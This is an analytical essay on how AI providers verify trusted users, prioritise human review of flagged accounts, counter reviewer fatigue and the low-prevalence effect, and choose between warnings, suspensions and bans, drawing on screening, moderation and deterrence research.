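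OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out a similar arrangement for its GPT-5.5 models. Approved users get more precise safeguards for defensive work, and a smaller number can use a specialized model for authorized attacks. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and can't pass their access to customers. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April that the program was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

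OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organizations. They must have a research purpose that fits their mission, name someone to watch for insider threats, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model offered to verified biologists and security teams is the same one that underlies the public Fable 5.2, with different safeguards.

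These programs probably help legitimate users more than they improve a detector's precision. Suppose half of the 9,800 false flags on the invented service's compliant accounts fall on biologists and security professionals, and the service verifies all of them and stops flagging their ordinary work. Precision would rise only from 0.45% to 0.60%, because low-harm violators would still account for most of the flags. The programs help more by letting a provider be much stricter with everyone else, once the people with the best reasons to ask have another way to get access.

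There is little evidence about how these programs affect misuse. In their descriptions of the programs, the companies don't report how many applicants they rejected, how many verified users later broke the rules or how many attacks the checks prevented. KEYT reports that Anthropic saw evidence its safeguards were working, but this evidence was about the safeguards in general. There is a little evidence about how much safeguards limit users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. The safeguards probably limit virologists much more than they limit the average scientist.

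### Profiling, privacy and exclusion

Even in the favorable example, 99,930 of the 100,000 people in the watched group are not dangerous. If the provider chose them by nationality or language, it would be treating them as suspects because of who they are. Medicine accepts some selection by such traits. The model in WISDOM used race and ethnicity as risk factors, but the consequence for a woman was a different schedule of scans, not suspicion of a crime. A provider can reduce the problem by choosing accounts by the kind of help requested, which users can control and which is more closely related to the harm. But it can't always avoid judging by place. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organization's legal environment among the reasons for refusal, because a government might force a member to hand over its access.

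Targeting can also appear to confirm the assumptions behind it. If the service screened only the watched group, every dangerous account its detector found would come from that group, and the original estimate of 70% would look too low. Running a strict check on everyone else guards against this error and helps find more dangerous accounts.

Both approaches raise privacy objections, since screening everyone subjects more people to automated scanning and targeting subjects fewer people to much more of it. In the example, extending the automated checks from the watched group to the whole service prevents about $12 million of harm a month, or $1.20 a month for each additional account. Someone who values the harm to a typical user of being scanned at more than this should prefer targeting, and that valuation may well depend on whether a person ever reads the flagged conversations.

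Identity checks also raise a privacy concern. Anthropic says that its contractor Persona, not Anthropic itself, holds users' IDs and selfies, and that contracts limit how its partners may use the data. Botcrawl's *Claude Now Requires ID Verification Through Persona* says many users worry that their identity is linked to their use of AI at all, whoever stores the picture. Limits on use don't fully address that worry, since data can leak and courts can demand it. Asking for ID only when someone wants a hazardous capability exposes fewer people to these risks.

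Verification also excludes legitimate users who lack credentials. Individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An independent biologist can't join OpenAI's life science program. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

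Anthropic softens the effect by letting everyone use its general models for tasks such as reviewing code, granting a lower tier while it considers a higher one, and allowing rejected applicants to reapply after seven days. These measures help people who are waiting for approval more than those who can never qualify. A researcher who gives up on a project because of the rules is a kind of false positive that no detector's error rate includes. A provider that wants to know all the harm targeting does has to look for these people separately, for instance by surveying rejected applicants.

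### Attackers who stay out of the watched group

Suppose half of the 70 dangerous users in the watched group work out what put them there and change their behavior to avoid being watched. The detector would then flag about 32 dangerous accounts in the group instead of 63. The danger would appear to the provider to have halved, but 65 dangerous users would be going unscreened.

The best defense is to restrict access to dangerous help instead of singling out suspicious people. If the service monitors users who seem suspicious but gives everyone the same answers, an attacker who seems ordinary can still get that help. Giving it only to verified users denies it to attackers who avoid verification. In the expected-harm formula, this reduces *u*, the amount by which AI raises the chance of success, even for attackers the provider never finds.

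This defense fails if classifiers don't recognize a disguised hazardous request, or if the attacker can get the same help from another company. It also does little to stop people with real credentials. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. A scientist in such a program could have a genuine degree, employer and research history. Verification is likely to stop more amateurs than professionals, so a provider still needs to monitor the people it has verified.

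When an attack requires many requests, close monitoring of a small group has many chances to catch the attacker. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 60 answered requests. A check with only a 5% chance of catching each request would catch at least one about 95% of the time if its misses were independent. The actual rate would probably be lower, because a disguise that works once will often work again.

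## Dividing human reviewers' time

If the hypothetical service flags 19,890 new accounts a month and its staff can review only 1,000, the backlog grows by 18,890 accounts a month unless a second automated check shortens the queue. Staff will never review most of the flagged accounts, so the provider has to decide which ones they should review. If it doesn't, staff will review accounts in the order they were flagged.

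### Working in order of arrival

A first-come queue seems fair, but it falls behind very quickly. If flags arrive at a rate of λ a month and staff review μ a month, an account flagged *t* months after the queue opens has to wait:

$$\text{wait} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu} - 1\right)t$$

On the invented service, an account flagged halfway through the first month waits more than nine months for review, and one flagged at the end of the first year waits almost 19 years. At the end of that first year, the backlog holds about 1,000 dangerous accounts, mixed in with more than 225,000 others.

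The order in which staff review accounts matters even when they can keep up on average. With the second check described earlier, they receive only 379 accounts a month. But suppose a new trick for getting around regional restrictions becomes popular, and 5,000 extra minor cases arrive in a week. If staff reviewed accounts in order of arrival, a dangerous account flagged the next day would wait about five months.

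### Comparing queue rules

Staff do much better if they review the 1,550 highest-scoring accounts, where they find about 39 dangerous accounts a month, as calculated earlier.

However, if staff work down from the highest scores, they will miss the same kind of misuse every month if the detector scores it too low. Suppose five of the 90 dangerous accounts that the detector flags belong to people developing biological weapons. The detector also flags 195 harmless accounts whose users ask about biology, and all 200 score below the top 1,550. The provider could reserve 200 reviews for this group and another 100 for accounts picked at random from the rest of the unread flags. The last column of the table counts each biological weapons case as ten, on the assumption that it could do ten times as much harm.

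| How staff use 1,000 reviews | Dangerous accounts found | Biological weapons cases among them | Total weighted by harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Order of arrival | 4.5 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Highest score first | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| 200 for biology, 800 by score | 36 | 5 | 81 |
| 200 for biology, 100 at random, 700 by score | 32 | 5 | 77 |

In principle, the provider doesn't need to reserve any reviews, because it could rank accounts by expected harm in a single list. An account in the biology group has a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 3.9% for one in the top 1,550, but it could do ten times the harm, so the list would put the biology group first. Reserved reviews protect against errors in the probabilities and severities used to rank accounts. They also stop a surge of one kind of misuse from crowding out the others. Staff can return any reserved reviews they don't need to the general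 queue.

The random reviews find about one dangerous account every seven months, which is hard to justify when staff could otherwise use the time to find nearly four a month. But the reviews show the provider accounts that it would never see if it trusted the scores completely. If they found three dangerous accounts in a month, the scores would almost certainly be missing something important. The provider can also use the results to retrain the detector, which would otherwise learn only from cases it already scored highly.

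### Risk and the value of a review

Sorting by risk assumes that every review does the same amount of good. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, dispute this for people who check answers written by AI. A reviewer may be unable to fix an answer that is almost certainly wrong, yet could quickly correct a less suspicious one from a table of figures. Park and colleagues propose ranking answers by:

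$$\text{review value} = \frac{r \times c \times h}{q}$$

Here *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how easily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is the harm it could do and *q* is the cost of the review. The estimate of *c* is the product of two scores between zero and one. The first is for whether the evidence shows what is wrong, and the second is for whether there is one clear correction.

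The rule was tested on 720 answers about company finances and scientific claims, half of which had been made wrong on purpose. There was time to review 144. Nearly all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk or by review value. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of those selected by review value, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

The size of this gain depends on the researchers' assumptions. They assigned *c* according to the type of error, and the type also largely determined which answers counted as correctable. When they changed their assumptions at random by up to 0.3, the new ranking still came out ahead 84% of the time. But in one run, it covered almost all the wrong numbers and none of the answers that exaggerated the scope of the evidence, an error the researchers rated as twice as harmful. When errors were weighted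 by harm, it left more error unreviewed than ranking by risk did.

The idea still applies to accounts if *c* stands for the chance that a review will settle the matter. Suppose one account has a 40% chance of being dangerous, but its owner uses a service with zero data retention, so a reviewer would need two hours and have only a 10% chance of reaching a firm conclusion. A second account has a 10% chance of being dangerous, but its history is complete, so a reviewer would need half an hour and have a 90% chance of reaching a firm conclusion. If confirming a dangerous account averts $500,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, the first review averts an expected $10,000 per hour and the second $90,000. Reviewers should therefore start with the second account, even though it is less likely to be dangerous.

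Attackers could exploit this rule by deleting conversations or spreading work over many accounts, which would make them harder to investigate and so move them down the queue. Park and colleagues didn't face this problem because they dealt with wrong answers, which don't adapt to avoid correction. A provider that ranks cases by review value therefore has another reason to reserve some time for serious cases that are hard to resolve.

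### OpenAI's review team

Little public information exists about how AI companies staff their review queues. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies". Its members can take action themselves, including banning accounts.

The Pulitzer Center's investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* is much less reassuring. It describes a "tiny group" that has to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up" with the disturbing content. Its title suggests that a correct judgment can come too late to be useful, as in the first-come queue on the invented service.

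The company's choice of what to look for also affects what reviewers see. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* covers a period when some users were having disturbing conversations with the chatbot, including about suicide. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and did not see how common these conversations were. Changing how reviewers prioritized their queue could not have helped, because these conversations weren't in it. Reading a small random sample of unflagged conversations might have revealed the problem sooner.

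*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Joseph Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Because these readers are not looking for misuse, counting everyone who reads chats would overstate the company's capacity to review it.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

In the example so far, reviewers recognize every dangerous account they open. Research on visual search suggests that real reviewers would often miss dangerous accounts if they were rare.

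In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for particular objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing anything unusual. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

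| | In normal work | In the laboratory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in their normal work. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. All 15 were therefore visible to at least some experts.

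Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because during the second reading the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful in the laboratory. The researchers could not test rarity alone, because radiologists would notice if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

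An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found that rarity did not change the area under radiologists' ROC curves, which measures how well they tell diseased cases from healthy ones. This is compatible with the mammography study's result because reviewers, like detectors, have a threshold. People who rarely see a real case may demand stronger evidence before they report one. They then miss more real cases and raise fewer false alarms, even though their ability to tell real cases from others is no worse. False alarms in the mammography study changed in the direction this explanation predicts, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

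Some misses are simpler slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who almost always give the same answer can get into the habit of answering too quickly. In one set of experiments, volunteers caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last response, and the researchers concluded that rarity might not generally cause high miss rates. In later experiments by Michael Van Wert and colleagues, people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. A button for reopening the last case would be an easy precaution, but it probably wouldn't solve the problem.

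Reviewers can also become good at finding common violations while still missing rare ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Finding fraud every day may therefore not prepare a reviewer to notice the year's only biological weapons case, which is a reason to give rare and serious subjects to specialists.

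All of these experiments used images. The effect could be smaller for text, because a reviewer reading a conversation has more time and context than someone glancing at a suitcase. If it were as large as in the mammography study, staff who open 39 dangerous accounts a month would miss 30% of them and identify only about 27.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts that didn't remove it, including filming people while they search, making them wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

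Researchers did eliminate the effect with another method, which asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target instead of deciding whether a target was present. But someone then has to decide whether each chosen item is actually a target, and when other researchers added that decision, the effect came back. It could also appear in staged review, where reviewers make the same kind of decision about accounts that a detector has flagged as suspicious.

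The most promising remedy is to add cases with known answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, of which only one improved the detection of rare targets. In that experiment, people saw short bursts of images in which targets were common and were told after each answer whether they were right. The method also increased false alarms.

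Becker and colleagues tried spreading the known cases through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. Adding 50 images with known answers helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images, whether the added images came in one block or one at a time. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

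Later experiments found the greatest benefit for the kinds of target that appeared most often in the added images. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback. A provider that plants fake fraud cases in its queue should therefore not expect reviewers to get better at noticing weapons development.

Planted cases also use up reviewers' time. In the experiment that spread them out, they raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the invented service's stricter queue, where 3.9% of accounts are dangerous, the provider would have to use about 220 of its 1,000 reviews on planted cases. The other 780 would cover 30 real dangerous accounts instead of 39. Even if reviewers then missed 12% of these instead of 30%, they would find about 27, the same number as without planted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives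 another reason for doubt, since planted cases in that study did not improve on having two people screen each image.

A small number of planted cases can still show how often reviewers miss real ones. Airport security in many countries does this by adding images of weapons to the X-ray scans of passengers' bags. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

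Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal rather than equal, although how often a target appeared had a stronger influence than its reward. Paying or promoting reviewers for the number of cases they close rewards the quick dismissals that lead to misses, so a provider that does this would do better to give extra credit for serious cases.

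### When categories widen

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants started calling some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. It happened even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

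If reviewers on an AI service saw fewer real threats, they might begin to treat a violent short story as a threat. The provider could then record a steady number of dangerous accounts while the actual number was falling.

Patrick Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compares this with the low-prevalence effect, in which people usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but also raise fewer false alarms. Feedback may explain the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Wanyi Lyu and colleagues found that people who learned whether each answer was right became more reluctant to report a rare target, while people who got no feedback became more willing. In 2022, Levari showed that the original result depends on the range and mix of examples people see, and that changing these can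 eliminate it.

Reviewers of AI misuse seldom learn whether someone they banned was really planning an attack, so they may be more likely to widen their categories of misuse than to narrow them. Drift in one direction won't necessarily cancel out drift in the other, since the same team could both miss real attackers and ban more novelists. A provider can check for drift by giving reviewers the same reference cases every few months, disguised so that reviewers don't recognize them, and comparing the decisions.

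### False alarms and fatigue

Security analysts, who monitor companies' networks for break-ins, have long worked with queues like these. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners complained of the very large number of false alarms, and said that checking them is tedious and can make analysts less sensitive to real attacks.

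They also explained that in most of these alarms, the software had correctly detected what it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual program. Alahmadi and colleagues call these alarms "benign triggers". Low-harm violators cause a similar problem on the invented service, and making the detector better at recognizing rule-breaking would not solve it. Showing the reviewer what is normal for the account might help.

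These are analysts' opinions, and the study didn't measure how much their performance fell. In a 2017 study of American clinics, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that doctors and nurses were 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder about a patient's care for each additional reminder they received during the visit. Repeated reminders had a particularly strong effect. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a new reminder, or that a heavy workload by itself made the problem worse. If reviewers behave similarly, a provider should worry less about how many cases reviewers read than about how many of those cases contain nothing new. Grouping an account's repeated flags into one case would be a simple way to start.

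### One reader or two

A provider can also decide how many people should read each case. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women, shows how a risk score can guide that decision. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. For half the women, chosen at random, software instead gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

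If a tenth of examinations get the top score, this rule requires an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction. The trial's interim results showed a 44% reduction.

Gommers and colleagues reported in the full results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI missed about a quarter fewer cancers, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

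The trial is good evidence that experts can spend much less time on low-risk cases without missing more disease. It doesn't show that moving their attention caused the higher detection rate, because the software also showed radiologists the score and marked suspicious areas in the images. Every woman in the trial had at least one human reader, whereas most flagged accounts on the invented service have none, so its provider has to weigh reading one account a second time against reading another for the first time.

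Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the dangerous accounts they open, two reviewers' misses are independent, and one reviewer's suspicion is enough to take a case further. The table compares the stricter queue with the much shorter queue that the second automated check produces.

| Queue | Readers per account | Accounts read | Reviews used | Dangerous accounts recognized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
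| Stricter threshold, 1,550 flags | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 27 |
| Stricter threshold, 1,550 flags | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 18 |
| After the second check, 379 flags | 1 | 379 | 379 | 57 |
| After the second check, 379 flags | 2 | 379 | 758 | 74 |

A second reader is a good use of time only once staff can read the whole queue. Until then, that time is better spent on an unread account. As with automated checks, a second reader adds less if both readers overlook the same things, so the second should have different expertise if possible and should decide before seeing the first reader's verdict.

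## Choosing between a warning, a restriction and a ban

A ban is often the wrong response once reviewers have judged an account. In the earlier examples, closing a minor violator's account prevented $5 of harm on average, while losing an account did $1,000 of damage to a harmless user. Even if a minor violator's loss counted for only a tenth as much, a ban would do 20 times as much damage as it prevented.

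### From refusing a request to closing an account

| Response | Effect on a wrongly flagged user | Effect on a dangerous user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one request | Loses one answer | Has to rephrase, and learns what triggers a refusal |
| Warning | Worries, or avoids legitimate subjects | May give up, or may hide the work better |
| Slower or weaker service | Waits longer or gets worse answers | Gets less help, but stays where staff can watch |
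| Identity check | Loses time and privacy, or access if they have no ID | Has to give a real name, use a false one or leave |
| Suspension | Loses days of work | Loses time, unless another account is ready |
| Ban | Loses the account and perhaps its history | Has to open a new account or change services |

OpenAI's help page on account warnings describes warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. It also says that OpenAI may disable an account if the owner doesn't complete a required identity check. For businesses that build on its models, OpenAI has a milder first step: holding back a reply while it runs more checks. If a business repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off access to the model, usually after seven days. Some users of OpenAI's coding tools see a message offering a faster but less capable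 model while a request waits for safety checks.

The same enforcement action can affect one user far more severely than another. A week without access might inconvenience a student but seriously harm a company whose product depends on the model. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's systems may occasionally flag legitimate security work, and an entire organization without user identifiers can temporarily lose access.

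A provider can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. Anthropic lets banned users download their data, although it may limit what they can get depending on the violation. This spares a wrongly banned user some of the loss without restoring an attacker's access to the model.

### A threshold for each response

The cost-based rule gives each response its own threshold, provided that the comparison is with the next mildest response and not with doing nothing. If a harsher response does Δ*c* more damage to a harmless user and averts Δ*h* more harm from a dangerous one, it is worthwhile when:

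$$p > \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + \Delta h}$$

In the expected-harm example, AI added $2 million of expected harm to an attack, and a ban had a 25% chance of removing that added harm. The table adds invented figures for a warning and a one-week suspension. The last column shows the thresholds for misuse that does a hundredth as much harm, as a fraud might.

| Response | Damage to a harmless user | Chance of removing the AI's contribution | Harm averted | Threshold for danger | Threshold for lesser harm |
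|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning | $5 | 1% | $20,000 | 0.025% | 2.4% |
| One-week suspension | $100 | 10% | $200,000 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Ban | $1,000 | 25% | $500,000 | 0.3% | 23% |

An account with a 10% chance of committing the lesser offense should therefore get a suspension, and one with a 30% chance should get a ban.

As before, the low thresholds for danger don't justify banning flagged accounts without a review. But even after a review, the rule would favor banning an account that staff thought had a 2% chance of being dangerous. The provider would then close 49 harmless accounts for each dangerous one.

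A provider that bans people only when danger is more likely than not is in effect treating a wrongful ban as $300,000 worse than a wrongful suspension, or it may distrust a calculation that rests on a guess about a $100 million attack. Either position is reasonable, because bans would certainly hurt harmless users to prevent an attack that might never happen. When the chance that a user is dangerous is only 2%, suspending the account while staff investigate is better than banning the user permanently.

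The figure for how much harm warnings avert is the most doubtful. If a warning mainly prompted attackers to hide their work, it would increase the expected harm, and no probability of danger would justify sending one. Warnings make more sense for people who have probably broken a minor rule than for people who may be planning an attack.

### What a middle option adds

Most research on detecting abuse covers only how to flag it. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, a paper from Meta, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) argue that the real task is choosing the response. Besides blocking a user or allowing them to continue, they describe "soft" actions, which add friction without shutting the user out. For example, a website might ask for a code sent by text message before accepting a suspicious login.

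With only two options, a provider has one threshold to adjust. A soft action, such as a warning, adds a second threshold, so the provider can treat doubtful cases differently from clear ones.

The invented service has 18,340 accounts that score between the looser and stricter thresholds compared earlier, and 30 of them are dangerous. Banning them all would avert $15 million of expected harm but do $18.3 million of damage to harmless users, so a service whose only option was a ban should leave these accounts alone. Suspending them for a week would avert $6 million of harm and do $1.8 million of damage, though a provider might still be unwilling to suspend 18,310 harmless users a month. Warning them would do only about $92,000 of damage and, if warnings work as well as the table assumes, avert $600,000 of harm.

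Wilson and colleagues turn the choice of responses into an optimization problem. If *a* is the set of responses to all accounts and *B* is the most harm to legitimate use that the company will accept, the aim is:

$$\min_a \sum_e \text{Abuse}(e \mid a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e \text{Cost}(e \mid a) \le B$$

where *e* runs over the accounts. From past cases, their system predicts how much abuse and inconvenience would follow each possible response to an account, then picks the response with the best balance. It regularly adjusts the weight on inconvenience to stay within the budget. It also sometimes tries a response whose effect is uncertain, because attackers may have found a way around the usual one.

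The researchers tested the system on scraping, the automated copying of users' data. They took accounts that classifiers had flagged with 90% precision and randomly assigned half to the new system and half to the existing rules. On Instagram, with about 1.1 million accounts, the new system reduced scraping by 59% over two weeks, and users were active on slightly more days. On Facebook, with about 990,000 accounts, it reduced scraping by 4.5%.

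The existing rules probably explain much of the difference. Instagram's rules either disabled an account or did nothing, while Facebook's could also send the user through a process for recovering a hacked account. Wilson and colleagues also put less work into tuning the Facebook version. The comparison suggests that adding a first option between doing nothing and disabling an account brings a large gain and that further refinement brings a smaller one, although the experiment didn't measure the two effects separately.

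Attackers adapted within weeks to one of the soft actions, a warning that users had to acknowledge. The warning cut scraping on Instagram by 15%, and the system at first chose it 13% of the time. A month later, the system chose it only 4% of the time because some scrapers had learned to resume scraping almost immediately. When a bug on Meta's side left people stuck in an identity check that asked for photos of their faces, the system stopped using the check two days after staff noticed the bug.

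An AI provider could copy the middle option more easily than the learning system. Scraping is common and its volume can be measured within days, but the invented service, with 100 dangerous accounts and perhaps no successful attack in a given month, would give a learning system almost no data. It is better suited to frequent, lesser misuse, such as spam or the mass collection of a model's answers. The system could also serve unusual but legitimate users poorly. Wilson and colleagues note that "power users" whose activity looks automated are too few to affect the overall measure of cost, so the system is barely penalized for treating them badly. Security researchers would be in the same position on an AI service.

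### Penalties when a new account is cheap

A response can also discourage people who have not yet broken a rule. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, modeled an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the risk of punishment. If *Y* is the gain, *f* the punishment in money terms, *p* the chance of receiving it and *U* the value the person places on an amount of money, the expected value of the crime is:

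$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

Someone indifferent to risk responds only to *pf*, the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A government could then halve its spending on detection, double the punishment and deter the same crimes more cheaply. But people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker cites early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

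Harsh but rare punishment is of little use to AI providers, because a banned attacker loses no more than it costs to get back in. If a new account and phone number cost $25, the penalty *f* is $25. An honest customer with years of work in an account loses far more. Making it harder to return, for instance by requiring an identity check, deters attackers more without making the ban harsher for others.

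Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offense to give an offender a reason to stop at the lesser one, a principle economists call marginal deterrence. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars and so may as well steal $5,000. Anthropic bans users both for being in unsupported locations and for repeated misuse. Someone who already expects a ban for using the service from an unsupported location therefore risks no further penalty on the service by asking for help with malware.

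Equal bans can still carry unequal expected penalties, however. Stigler points out that the state also pursues serious offenders more persistently, which raises their chance of punishment. On the invented service, the two automated checks send staff 81% of dangerous accounts each month but only 0.1% of low-harm violators. If staff banned them all, the expected penalty would be 810 times as high for a dangerous user as for a low-harm violator. But if a new account costs $25, those penalties would be only about $20 and 2.5 cents, and $20 would not stop someone who was planning an attack.

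Marginal deterrence matters mostly for people who would mind losing their accounts, such as business customers and verified professionals. A ban works against a determined attacker by delaying them until they open a new account, but a new account does not undo a referral to the police.

In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) analyzed a case in which the authorities monitor all offenses at the same rate but can vary how often and how harshly they punish each. This resembles running a detector on every account. They concluded that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. A provider could apply this by recording trivial violations without responding to them.

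Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence too, as Stigler observed, because obeying the rules offers less protection. If a service banned 80% of real attackers and 20% of harmless security researchers, its rules would deter attacks only as much as if it banned 60% of attackers and no innocent users.

### Evidence on warnings, suspensions and bans

Nearly all the evidence about how people respond to enforcement comes from social media and games, and for minor violations it is fairly encouraging. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook automatically deleted a comment and warned the commenter when a classifier's score for violence and incitement passed a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold were nearly alike, so the researchers could compare what the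 commenters did next almost as if Facebook had chosen at random whom to penalize.

Users just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next week. For first-time offenders, a deletion with a warning lowered that number by about 0.12, or roughly half, and the effect was still present after 28 days. These users also commented less at first but soon returned to about their usual rate. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on its author. If the warning caused the reduction, an AI provider that quietly switched someone to a weaker model would limit the harm without teaching the person anything.

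Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted only the violations that Facebook's systems caught, so a user who learned to avoid the classifier would look the same as one who had stopped breaking the rules. This weakness in their result would matter more on an AI service.

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2023) found that warning Twitter users about a possible suspension reduced their hateful language only temporarily. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) cites a study of Wikipedia in which users were more likely to break rules after a temporary block, but the study did not establish that the block was the cause.

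The best evidence on suspensions comes from Roblox, an online gaming platform. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025), in *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, randomly varied the length of suspensions for about 774,000 users over 26 days. They grouped accounts that appeared to belong to the same person, so they could see offenses committed from a second account.

| | First violation in a month | Second violation in a month |
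|---|---:|---:|
| Suspensions compared | 1 hour and 1 day | 1 day and 3 days |
| Reoffended after the shorter one | 27% | 47% |
| Relative reduction from the longer one | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Reduction while only the longer one was in force | 33% | 26% |
| Reduction after three weeks | 3.1% | 4.6% |

After the shorter suspension expired, the longer one stopped only a quarter to a third of offenses, although it should have stopped all of them while it lasted. Gleason and colleagues conclude that users probably switched to other accounts. Longer suspensions worked best on people with no earlier violations, whose reoffending fell by 12.6%, compared with 4.4% for those with five or more. Roblox excluded extremely serious violations from the experiments.

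Bans drive many people off a service, but some come back or go elsewhere. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) summarizes studies in which a large fraction of users left after bans, while a few evaded the bans and continued. In *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), 454 accounts whose owners Twitter had banned were five times as active on Gettr, a rival network, as a matched group. That figure covers only banned users who moved to Gettr, and people in the matched group who still had Twitter accounts could also spend time there.

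People who move can also become more extreme. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) describes how Reddit's closure of a forum for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships, led to two independent forums that grew quickly. But bans can still reduce a person's influence, as *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports.

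That benefit is the least relevant to AI services. Someone using a chatbot to develop a weapon needs no audience, so moving to another service sets them back only if its model is less useful. The evidence about second accounts is much more likely to apply. The kind of resale that *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes makes the problem worse, because banning a reseller's account stops the reseller for a while, but the person misusing the model may never notice.

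The findings about minor offenders probably apply to AI services too, since a warning on any service can teach someone a rule they didn't know. There is little reason to expect warnings to have the same effect on dangerous users. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of Reddit, found that moderating the most serious violations could reduce people's participation but could not get them to follow the rules. In such cases, it recommends acting against accounts instead of improving the wording of messages. It also found that users complied more after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators, so automating warnings for minor violations may do little to reduce their effectiveness.

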